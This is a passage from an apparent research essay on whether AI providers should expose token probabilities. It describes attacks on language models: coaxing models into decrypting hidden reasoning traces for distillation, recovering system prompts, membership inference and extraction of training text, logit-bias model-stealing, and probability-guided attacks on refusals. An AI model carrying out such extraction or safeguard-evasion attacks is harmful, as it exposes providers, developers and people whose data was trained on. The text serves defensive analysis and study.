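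*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, put the whole set of example answers used to fine-tune DeepSeek R1 at 6.4 billion tokens. Even a third of 150 billion would be about eight times that.

The operators who attacked OpenAI in July 2026 also wanted text, specifically the reasoning traces that the company hides. OpenAI described in September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, how they manipulated its models into reproducing these traces. OpenAI sends each trace to the user's computer encrypted, so that the user can send it back with the next request. Tom's Hardware reports that one method was to take the encrypted trace from one conversation and ask a model in another to decrypt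 it. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were working together. It also said that the attempts didn't necessarily succeed.

Outside researchers found a similar weakness when they gave encrypted traces to a smaller model from the same company and it wrote them out in plain text. They also gave open-weight models the first few words of traces from closed models, and Kimi K3 often continued them much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol had. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* quotes the researchers' warning that this similarity "cannot causally establish distillation".

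None of the methods in these accounts relies on logprobs. The methods that Frontier Model Forum and CNAS list, such as collecting reasoning traces, generating training examples and having the teacher grade answers, don't rely on them either. Frontier Model Forum notes that a company distilling its own model may use the teacher's probabilities, whereas an attacker often has only the teacher's outputs.

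Attackers may still find logprobs useful. Those who targeted Claude couldn't get them, because Claude didn't return any. OpenAI still returned logprobs from some models with reasoning off, but the operators in July pursued reasoning traces instead. They may have considered the traces more valuable, or they may have wanted to copy models in a mode that returned no logprobs.

### Reasoning traces

*Combatting adversarial distillation*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes a test of how much the hidden traces help a student model. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. It trained one copy on what a customer sees (the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools) and the other on the exact traces.

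OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact traces usually did better after the first round of fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only when the students could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better when they had less. OpenAI concluded that hiding the traces can limit the transfer of hacking skills. The results support this under some conditions, but they also show that a student can learn a great deal from ordinary visible output.

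No student in the study received logprobs, so it doesn't show how logprobs compare with traces. But it helps to explain why a provider might return logprobs with reasoning off and refuse them with reasoning on. Each logprob comes with its token. If an interface returned the top 20 logprobs at every position of a hidden trace, as proposed in the O'Reilly essay, anyone could read most of the trace by taking the sampled or most likely token at each position.

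Logprobs for only the final answer are a much smaller concern, because they add little information beyond the text once the reasoning trace has determined the answer. They could even mislead a student model trained without the trace, by teaching it to assign high probability to answers it can't work out.

Both companies have since made traces harder to get. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attempts to recover the reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods have reduced the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Providers can also change the sampled text so that a student model learns less from it, as Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Antidistillation Sampling*.

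### Whether logprobs would reduce the number of requests

One argument for releasing logprobs is that withholding them doesn't prevent distillation. In the campaigns, rivals collected hundreds of billions of tokens from a model that doesn't offer logprobs. CNAS argues that if the practice weren't helping them, it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market. More directly, DeepSeek showed that other models can learn to reason from the traces R1 writes, without any logits.

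This argument shows that distillation doesn't require logprobs. A provider that withholds them can reply that they might still reduce the number of requests a distiller needs, which would affect detection as well as the bill. Anthropic recognises distillers largely by their volume, from tens of thousands of similar prompts across hundreds of coordinated accounts. A campaign that needed a tenth as many exchanges would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer.

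The reply becomes stronger as other defences improve. A distiller that can collect 16 million exchanges can make up for noisy data by collecting more. If safeguards remove 90% of those exchanges, 1.6 million remain, and anything that makes each one more useful matters more. To fully offset the safeguards, logprobs would have to make each exchange ten times as useful, or a hundred times as useful if the safeguards remove 99%.

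Nobody has shown that logprobs have an effect of that size on a large model. Khanbayov and Kurban compared short lists with full distributions, and OpenAI compared visible output with traces. Nie and colleagues did add logits to text, but they used a tiny model, and the text alone had already transferred almost all of its skill. Measuring the gain from a real campaign is even harder. CNAS points out that someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data.

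Measuring what logprobs add to text would be much easier, because it doesn't require a secret model. Researchers could take a large open-weight teacher whose licence allows distillation, train two students from a different model family on the same responses, and also give one student the teacher's top 20 logprobs for each token. Repeating this with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 responses would show how many more responses the text-only student needs to match the other. If it needs only slightly more, providers lose their main commercial reason for withholding logprobs from answers written without reasoning. If it needs ten times as many, providing logprobs could cancel out the effect of a 90% cut in the number of responses distillers collect.

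## Whether probabilities expose hidden prompts and training data

Distillation mainly harms the company that built the teacher. A model's outputs can also expose text that belongs to other people, such as the instructions a developer wrote for a chatbot, or the emails, medical notes and books in the training data. An outsider might try to recover the instructions, find out whether a particular text was in the training data, or get the model to reproduce training text. These attacks require different kinds of access, and probabilities help much more with some than with others.

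### How probabilities carry traces of earlier text

Most chatbots have a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the developer places before the user's message. These instructions may set the chatbot's role, tone and rules, and developers often want to keep them secret.

The model computes its hidden vector from all the text so far, so the instructions can affect the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a hidden instruction to talk about buildings raises the logit of "roof" in the four-token example from 0 to 0.2. The probability of "roof" rises from 0.032 to 0.039, and the probability of "sofa" falls from 0.644 to 0.639. A user with logprobs sees the change in one request, while a user who counts text responses would need about 6,000 with the instruction and 6,000 without it to be reasonably sure of the difference.

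These traces can persist far into a text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym, then measured how the model's next-token probabilities changed at different distances from that word. The KL divergence, which gives most weight to likely tokens, could fall to zero, but differences remained when the researchers compared the individual bits of the probabilities at 16-bit precision. Much of the information about earlier text is therefore in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

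### Recovering a hidden prompt

Morris and colleagues trained a second model, called an inverter, to work backwards from probabilities to the prompt. They collected 2.33 million prompts, ran them through Llama 2 7B, and gave the inverter all 32,000 next-token probabilities for each prompt. The inverter recovered 27% of new prompts word for word from the base model's probabilities and 23% from the chat version's. Many of its mistakes were close to the real prompt, such as turning a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into a similar one about *The Catcher in the Rye*. An inverter given the chat model's text instead of its probabilities recovered no prompts exactly.

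The inverter recovered prompts poorly from the probabilities of the most likely tokens unless almost all of the other tokens were included too. A top-20 list from a single position is therefore of little use for this attack, though the experiment didn't test short lists from many positions.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* by using the probabilities from many positions in the reply. This helps because some words in a prompt have little visible effect until the model reaches the part of its answer that depends on them. Their method, PILS, doesn't need the full vector of logprobs at each position. A model's outputs have only about d dimensions, so slightly more than d logprobs contain all the same information. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they estimate that this takes about 4,600 logprobs per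 position instead of 100,277.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat. The researchers trained PILS on general instructions, so the last two columns show how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

| Method | What the attacker sees | General instructions | Programming requests | Requests from Anthropic's safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
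| Asking the model to repeat its prompt | Text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Output-to-prompt (O2P), a text-based inverter | Text | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Morris and colleagues' best version | Full vector at one position | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| PILS, one position | Slightly more than d logprobs | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS, 64 positions | Slightly more than d logprobs at each position | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

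With enough positions, attacks using probabilities did clearly better than attacks using text in this comparison, but the advantage depends on the model. On the base version of Llama 2, the best simple request to repeat the prompt recovered 61.5% of the programming prompts, compared with 48.1% for PILS. The newer Llama 3 Instruct was harder to attack, and PILS recovered 32.6% of the general instructions and 5.1% of the requests from Anthropic's data.

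PILS also did much worse on system prompts, the prompts developers most want to protect, than on general instructions. Nazir and colleagues scored the overlap between the tokens of the recovered and original prompts from 0 to 100. PILS scored 88.9 on general instructions, but 38.3 and 34.1 on two collections of system prompts. After further training on 50 examples from each collection, it scored 50.7 and 43.7.

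The number of logprobs required is another obstacle. At 4,600 logprobs per position, recovering one prompt from 64 positions takes about 294,000 logprobs. An attacker who gets four per request, as in the attack on OpenAI's output matrix, would need about 74,000 requests. Training the inverter on two million prompts, with 32 positions each, would require about 290 billion logprobs from the target model.

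The attacker could train the inverter on an open model and use it on a closed one, but PILS doesn't transfer well between models. When Nazir and colleagues applied an inverter trained on Llama 2 to Mistral 7B Instruct, it had an overlap score of 37.7 on general instructions, compared with 61.0 for O2P, which uses only text. They suggest that PILS learns details specific to one model's probabilities, while a text-based inverter has to learn more general patterns. They also point out that removing logit bias would block their attack.

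### Recovering a prompt from text alone

In 2023, Morris and colleagues wrote that the only foolproof way to protect a prompt was to return text without probabilities and set the temperature to 0. Later attacks suggest that this isn't enough, because a single text response can reveal the prompt.

*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trained an inverter on a large amount of text generated by the target model, with the tokens in reverse order, so that it learned to predict the previous token instead of the next one. The paper then fine-tuned the inverter on 400 prompts and the target model's responses. Given one response, the inverter recovered 65% of prompts exactly from Qwen3-0.6B, a chat model with 0.6 billion weights, and 17% from Llama 2 7B Chat. O2P recovered 25% from the same Qwen model.

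The 65% is higher than any of the table's results for general instructions, but the tests aren't comparable. Suhail and colleagues used only 100 test prompts, which were short and came from the same collection as the 400 used for fine-tuning. When they applied the Qwen inverter to responses from GPT-4o, it recovered far fewer prompts exactly, though the reconstructions were often similar in meaning to the originals.

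In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of attack on the same prompts. Averaged over eight datasets of user prompts, Morris and colleagues' method recovered 0.05% of prompts exactly, O2P recovered 4.0%, and their own text-based method recovered 10.4%. These results probably understate what probabilities can reveal, because they trained on 15,000 prompts from each dataset, far fewer than the 2.33 million in the original experiment, and didn't test PILS. Their method also requires the target model's weights, although it reads only text from the service under attack.

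Ye and colleagues' method reconstructed system prompts from the responses to eight questions. It recovered only 0.4% of the prompts word for word, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated 94.2% of the reconstructions as matching the originals. A competitor who wants to imitate a chatbot needs only the meaning of its instructions, so the text of the responses may be enough. Exact recovery matters more if the prompt contains a password or a customer's details.

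*Just Ask* (2026) reports using conversation alone to obtain the system prompts of all 41 models it tested. Developers therefore can't count on keeping a system prompt secret, even if the provider returns no probabilities.

Whether logprobs expose a hidden prompt also depends on who receives them. When a company builds a chatbot on a commercial model, the provider sends the logprobs to the company, which wrote the system prompt. The chatbot's users usually see only text, so logprobs can expose the prompt to them only if the company passes the numbers on. But if the provider adds its own hidden instructions, the company receives logprobs that depend on instructions it did not write.

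### Telling whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a model was trained on a particular text. Training raises the probability of the texts a model learns from, so the simplest test is to compute a text's average logprob and guess that the text was in the training data if the average is high. But predictable texts get high averages and unusual texts get low ones, whether or not the model trained on them. Better tests correct for this by comparing the average with how well ordinary software can compress the text, or with the average from another model.

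One of the strongest tests, LiRA, uses many reference models trained on random halves of a dataset, so that any given text is in the training data of about half of them. Suppose the models trained on a text give it an average logprob of −2.9 per token, the others give it −3.0, and individual models in each group typically vary by 0.1. If the target model gives −2.92, that result is only 1.35 times as likely for a model trained on the text as for one that wasn't. Starting from even odds, the probability that the text was in the target's training data rises to only 57%.

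*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well LiRA works on language models. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and measured LiRA's success with AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. When the models saw each text once and trained on a standard amount of data for their size, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. LiRA was more successful when the training data was repeated. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

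An outsider can't train the 128 copies of a commercial model that this version of the test would require. Simpler tests do worse, and *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they barely beat guessing. But commercial models are much larger than those Hayes and colleagues tested, and in their experiments larger models were more vulnerable when the amount of training data was fixed. The results therefore don't guarantee that the largest models are safe.

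Some papers report much better results because of how they chose their test data. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.765 to 0.871 for an existing method on the WikiMIA benchmark, and higher ones for its own methods. WikiMIA treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 1 January 2023 as unseen, so a method can score well by distinguishing old topics from new ones. Hayes and colleagues argue that this flaw undermines the high scores in many earlier papers.

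*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids the problem by using the order of Pythia's training data. It compares texts used in training by step 97,000 with texts used later, and tests the model saved at that step. Classifiers given only the texts couldn't tell the two groups apart, so a membership test has to use the model's outputs to succeed. Current tests had limited success here.

Membership is easier to detect when a company fine-tunes a model on a small private dataset. The test in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) focuses on tokens that are hard for a model to predict. On small models fine-tuned on clinical notes, it reached an AUROC of 0.884 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.866 for Llama 3.2 1B. Fine-tuning is also the more worrying case for privacy, because knowing that someone's notes were in a hospital's dataset could reveal that they were a patient there.

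Weak evidence can also add up over many documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership tests do work on language models when the tester combines the results for multiple documents. If a test has an AUROC of only 0.55 for one document, averaging its scores over 100 documents could raise this to about 0.90, assuming the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. A newspaper checking whether a company trained on its archive could therefore benefit much more than someone asking about a single email.

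All of these likelihood tests need logprobs for the text in the prompt, which OpenAI no longer provides. The top 20 logprobs for each newly generated token don't replace them, since the reply will rarely contain the text being tested.

### Measuring how easily a model reproduces a text

A model can reproduce a passage only if it gives every token in it a high enough probability. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.98, the model has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of writing the whole passage after the right opening. At 0.9 per token, the chance is about 0.5%.

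But a user who makes five attempts has about a 90% chance of getting the first passage, and about 450 attempts give the same chance of getting the second. At temperature 0, the model would write either passage on the first attempt, because any token with a probability above 0.5 is the most likely one.

Prompt scoring lets an auditor calculate the chance that a model would produce a passage in a single attempt, without generating the passage. It also lets the auditor check every passage in a document at once. A document of 1,000 tokens contains 951 overlapping passages of 50 tokens. Generating a continuation for each would take 47,550 steps, while one pass through the model scores them all.

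A membership test can correctly identify a text as training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that one such test, LiRA, rated most likely to be in a model's training data, and 713 of them were. They calculated how likely the model was to generate the next 50 tokens of each text when given the first 50. Even the easiest of the 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

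Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, distinguish membership, meaning whether a text was in the training data, from reproduction. Evidence of membership depends on how much training raised the text's probability, while the risk of reproduction depends on how high that probability is now. If training raises a passage's probability from 10^−30 to 10^−20, the increase is strong evidence of membership, but the model is still extremely unlikely to write the passage. A standard legal notice might have a probability of 0.4 with or without training on that copy, so the model reproduces it easily and its membership is almost undetectable. A model with a low score on a membership test may therefore still repeat private text. The paper also proves that differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, doesn't by itself rule out reproduction.

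Liu and colleagues propose a measure for the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the best sampling settings for every token. The auditor runs the document through the model once and finds where the model ranks each true token. A token ranked r-th can have a probability of at most 1/r, because the r − 1 tokens ranked above it are at least as likely. If 47 tokens in a 50-token passage rank first, two rank second and one ranks fourth, the chance of reproducing the passage is at most 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1 in 16.

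The measure also accounts for interfaces that return only some probabilities, which the researchers assume are typically the top 20. For tokens on that list, they use 1/r, where r is the token's rank. For tokens outside it, they use the model's actual probability. Real attackers can't reach the worst case, because they would have to know the rank of each correct token in advance.

Liu and colleagues used this measure to audit an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, with text from BookSum, a dataset built from books. About 20% of the passages fell below a threshold of 2^32 expected attempts. For a version of the model trained to follow instructions and then to avoid copying its training data, the share was 0.4%. Restricting the interface as well reduced the share to 0.03%.

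The threshold behind the 20% is about 4.3 billion attempts by an ideal attacker, or more than 200 billion tokens for a single 50-token passage, so the figure doesn't mean that a user could get a fifth of these books out of the model. Liu and colleagues also found in other tests that models could reproduce some text they hadn't trained on, so a high score doesn't prove that a book was in the training data. The audit is more useful for comparing models and defences, and here it shows that further training can make copying much harder.

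Returning fewer probabilities lowers the risk that Liu and colleagues estimate, because their measure assumes that attackers can choose the best settings only for tokens whose probabilities they see. But restricting them doesn't change how often the model writes a passage at its normal settings.

### How much harm the probabilities add

When a model reproduces its training data, the harm comes from the text it outputs. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that access to text output alone was enough to extract text from books through commercial models. Withholding logprobs doesn't stop a model from repeating a memorised email to someone who prompts it with the right opening words.

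An attacker who uses prompt scoring must already have the passage, so the score reveals no new text. The main exception is a secret with few possible values. An attacker who knows everything in a record except a four-digit code could score all 10,000 possibilities and see which one the model gives the highest probability. Training the model to refuse requests for the code may keep the code out of its replies, but the model could still give the correct code a higher probability than the others. Prompt scoring adds a privacy risk in cases like this, especially for models fine-tuned on personal records.

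Prompt scoring would also help authors and privacy regulators, who already have the text they want to check. Without it, they have to try to make the model write the passage. If they fail, they can't easily tell whether the model hasn't memorised the passage or whether a filter or further training kept it out of the reply. Liu and colleagues could audit Llama because its weights are public, but an author can't run the same test on a closed model without prompt scoring. Withholding the feature therefore protects the provider from evidence of copying, as well as the people whose data it trained on.

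## Misuse, and what changes when the weights are public

A model that returns only text already carries some risk of misuse, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or run a scam. Providers also have to consider how much giving out probabilities would add to that risk.

### The harm that probabilities add

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of difference marginal risk, meaning the extra risk that open-weight models create compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. NTIA, a US government agency, adopted much the same definition in its 2024 report on open weights.

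The natural comparison for a model that returns token probabilities is the same model returning only text. Suppose 100 people a month would get harmful help from the text-only version, and 103 would if the interface also returned token probabilities. The marginal risk of returning them is the harm that the three additional people would do.

Kapoor and colleagues propose that researchers estimate marginal risk by naming the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing risk and defences, showing what risk the new technology adds, assessing how easily society could defend against the added risk, and stating their assumptions. When they checked seven studies of misuse of open models against these steps, six fell short. They stress that these six are insufficient to show an increase in risk, which doesn't make them wrong.

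Carlini and colleagues note that models are generally easier to attack when outsiders know more about them. Token probabilities can help automated attacks get past a model's refusals.

The amount of harm depends largely on the provider's other controls, such as monitoring requests, checking customers' identities, limiting how much each account can send, banning accounts, and filtering the model's output. An output filter checks the same text whether or not logprobs come with it. If a filter caught 95% of the harmful answers in the example, and worked equally well on both groups, the number of people would fall from 100 to five, and the additional number from three to 0.15.

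These controls can fail, and some providers sell features that weaken a model's safeguards more directly than logprobs do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can override a hosted model's safety training if the provider lets them fine-tune it. A provider that offers fine-tuning but withholds logprobs for fear of misuse may be addressing the smaller risk.

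However, judging each step only by its marginal risk can miss how risk accumulates. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over successive model releases, even if each release looks acceptable. The same could happen with interface features. Ten features that each raise the risk by 2% would together raise it by about 22%.

### Combining the probabilities of two models

Developers can also use probabilities to steer a model without changing its weights. Suppose a furniture shop wants a large model to write in its house style, which prefers "couch" to "sofa". It fine-tunes a small model on its catalogue, which is cheap, and measures how the fine-tuning changed the small model's logits. It then adds that change to the large model's logits:

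z_combined = z_large + (z_tuned − z_untuned)

If fine-tuning raised the small model's logit for "couch" by 1.5 and left the others unchanged, the large model's logits for "sofa", "couch", "floor" and "roof" go from 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 3.5, 1 and 0. The probability of "couch" rises from 0.237 to 0.582, and that of "sofa" falls from 0.644 to 0.353. The shop repeats the calculation for every token.

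Researchers call this proxy tuning. The large model writes roughly as if the shop had fine-tuned it, and the shop can adjust the strength of the effect at any time. Adding only half of the change gives "couch" a probability of 0.397. The method works equally well with logprobs or logits.

The method is awkward to use through a commercial interface. The models need the same vocabulary, and the shop has to send a separate request for every token and have the interface continue a half-written reply. If the interface returns only the top 20 logprobs, the shop can reorder the most likely tokens but can't reliably bring in a word from outside the list. Developers who run open-weight models themselves don't have these interface problems.

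### When anyone can run the model

Someone who runs an open-weight model can compute every logit, whatever limits providers put on their interfaces, and the developer can't see the requests or ban the user. The developer can ask download sites to remove the model, but Kapoor and colleagues note that existing copies stay in circulation. A commercial provider can quickly stop returning logprobs, although it can't take back what users have already collected.

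Access to the logits adds little to the misuse of an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can also retrain it. According to Tse and colleagues, further training can often undo a model's safety training, and a skilled team can then share the altered model with people who couldn't have made it themselves.

Some open models refuse so little that a misuser may not need to retrain them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute similarly says that safeguards largely did not get in the way of its tests of recent open models.

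Removing dangerous material from the training data is one defence that can survive release. Tse and colleagues consider it among the most durable options, because later users can't reactivate an ability that the model never learned. Full access to the logits can't recover the missing knowledge either. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it.

Few people can run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for it uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most users therefore rent such a model from a hosting company, and Chauvin and colleagues found that hosts often return no logprobs.

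Anyone can download an open model's weights, so a host doesn't protect them by limiting logprobs. The host may just want to save bandwidth or keep its interface simple. Hosts can do more about misuse by monitoring their customers, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them on this.

### What licences say about training on outputs

Open weights make distillation technically easy but not necessarily legal. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or if the teacher model has a permissive licence. It describes adversarial distillation as often breaking the developer's terms of use, and worries that the student model may gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

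Licences for open models differ on whether people may use a model's outputs to train other models. Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't forbid this. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model's output to improve other large language models, and that wording would presumably cover logits as well as text.

Such bans are hard to enforce. Kapoor and colleagues observe that malicious users can easily ignore restrictions on open models, and a company that computes logits on its own machines leaves no record with the developer. A commercial provider sees the requests and can close the account. Licence terms probably affect university researchers and established companies most, since they could be sued or have to say publicly how they trained their models.

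### Whether open models make withholding pointless

Withholding a closed model's logprobs may seem pointless if open models are nearly as capable. Someone who wants probabilities for a harmful purpose can download an open model and compute all of them without a provider monitoring them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes a similar argument about restricting access to closed models with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If it is too late to restrict the models themselves, restricting their logprobs looks even less useful.

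This argument depends on how far behind the open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

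The research group Epoch AI has published separate estimates for general ability and for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity estimate is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
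| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, possibly because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, likewise expected Kimi K3 to do worse in practical use than its benchmark scores suggested. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

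A defender of withholding can reply that even a short gap between open and closed models may contain the most dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Progress can also come in jumps. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network it got only as far as a model from November 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had not caught up with them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

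AISI sees the gap as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In this case they had little time. Lambert (2026) judged in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the next version, GLM-5.3, had reached the level of Mythos by early autumn. Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

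Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by this, but nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert also pointed out that an attacker needs more than a working exploit. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

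This reply is a good reason to keep safeguards on the most capable models, because the size of the gap affects how much is at stake if they fail. The reply supports withholding logprobs only if logprobs help people get past those safeguards, and neither the estimates of the gap nor the tests of open models measure that. A provider that started returning 20 logprobs from its best model would still have its filters, its monitoring and its power to ban accounts. A developer that releases the weights loses all three.

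The claim that open models make withholding pointless also applies only to misuse. A good open model does little to weaken the case for withholding logprobs to protect a provider's weights or slow down distillation. The logits of Kimi K3.1 Pro reveal nothing about the hidden width of GPT-6 Astra, and for distillation they are no substitute for the outputs of a teacher model that is three months ahead.

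### Whether open models are enough for researchers

If open models are only a few months behind, researchers may not need logprobs from closed ones either. Open weights already suit many experiments better than a commercial interface, and a three-month delay matters less to most scientists than to someone who wants the newest hacking abilities. Kapoor and colleagues add that a closed model's safety measures can make some research impossible, such as simulating how people behave online, including their toxic comments.

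But the headline gap describes the best open models, which many laboratories can't run. Tom's Hardware reports that in Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. It notes that these differences amount to more than four months of progress. Laboratories could rent a larger model from a host, but then they would see only the logprobs the host returns.

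Open weights also rarely come with the training data. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none of which included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, requires. Without the data, researchers can't compare a model's probabilities with what it was trained on, as Izzo did with Pythia. The models that do come with their data are mostly smaller or older. Logprobs from closed models wouldn't solve this problem, since their training data isn't released either.

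Open models can't replace closed ones in research on how a particular commercial product behaves or on abilities that only closed models have. So a company that withholds logprobs because its best model has dangerous abilities that no open model has can't also tell outside safety researchers to study those abilities on an open model.

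## Partial release: fewer tokens, added noise and vetted access

Some research needs token probabilities from closed models, and a provider can supply some of them without giving every customer the full set. It can return probabilities for fewer tokens, add noise to the values, restrict other features of the interface, or give access only to people it has vetted.

### Shorter lists

Without logit bias, a list of 20 tokens is far too short to reveal a model's width. With logit bias, the number of tokens listed, K, affects only the speed of the attack. For a vocabulary of 100,000, a full vector takes about 5,300 requests at K = 20, compared with 25,000 at K = 5 and 100,000 at K = 2. Even at K = 1, an attacker can use the slower and less accurate method that Carlini and colleagues designed for the top logprob alone.

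A very small K harms graded verdicts more than yes-or-no verdicts. The two essays from the earlier example, which differed only in their second most likely grade, look identical at K = 1 but can be told apart at K = 2. Yes-or-no verdicts lose little information even at K = 1, because nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the other answer.

### Rounding and noise

A provider could round every logprob to two decimal places. An attacker who can choose any bias would still learn each difference between logits to within 0.01, and could recover further digits by changing the bias in small steps and watching for the rounded value to change. Rounding works better against the K = 1 method. Lowering the logit of a token with probability p by 1 raises the top logprob by only about 0.63p, so doing this to a token much rarer than 1% would usually leave the rounded value unchanged.

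For researchers, rounding mainly affects answers with a probability close to 1. A probability above 0.995 rounds to a logprob of 0.00, so a YES at 0.999 looks the same as one at 0.9999. If the list also includes NO, the user can tell the two apart by NO's logprob, which is −6.91 in the first case and −9.21 in the second.

Storing the model's weights at lower precision does not protect against the attack as rounding the output does. When Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 7B with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, it recovered the same width with the same number of requests as at higher precision.

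Noise is harder to remove, provided it stays the same when a user repeats a prompt. If the server adds fresh random noise to every response, an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the results. Averaging 40 responses shrinks the noise by a factor of about six, and Boyle and colleagues found that fresh noise stopped protecting the width at around that many repeats. They tried several alternatives on Mistral 7B, an open model, and some failed. Multiplying each prompt's logits by a random factor of up to 11 badly damaged the model's text but left the width visible. Sorting the noise to match the order of the logits kept their ranking the same but gave the noise a pattern that revealed the width.

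They solve this by calculating the noise from the hidden vector with a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so repeating it doesn't help an attacker, and different prompts get unrelated noise. In the strongest version, the server first passes the logits through a function that keeps their order. The researchers report that this version withstood every attack they considered and kept output quality high.

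Servers don't always produce exactly the same hidden vector for the same prompt. Even a tiny rounding difference would give completely different noise, so an attacker could repeat the prompt and average the noise away. The provider would have to make the computation repeatable or round the hidden vector before using the key.

If attackers can't average the noise away, researchers can't either. Suppose it typically moves each logprob by 0.1. The average over a 500-token document would be off by only about 0.004, so perplexity would still be usable, but the document's total logprob would be off by about 2.2, making its probability wrong by a factor of nine. Changes to the model would also be harder to track, because even a trivial update would change all the noise.

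Altering the scores can also hinder attempts to extract private training data. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that looks for positions where the model is uncertain, and a defence that rewrites the logits to hide those positions. An attacker can get around the defence by estimating the probabilities from repeated samples, but this takes many more requests.

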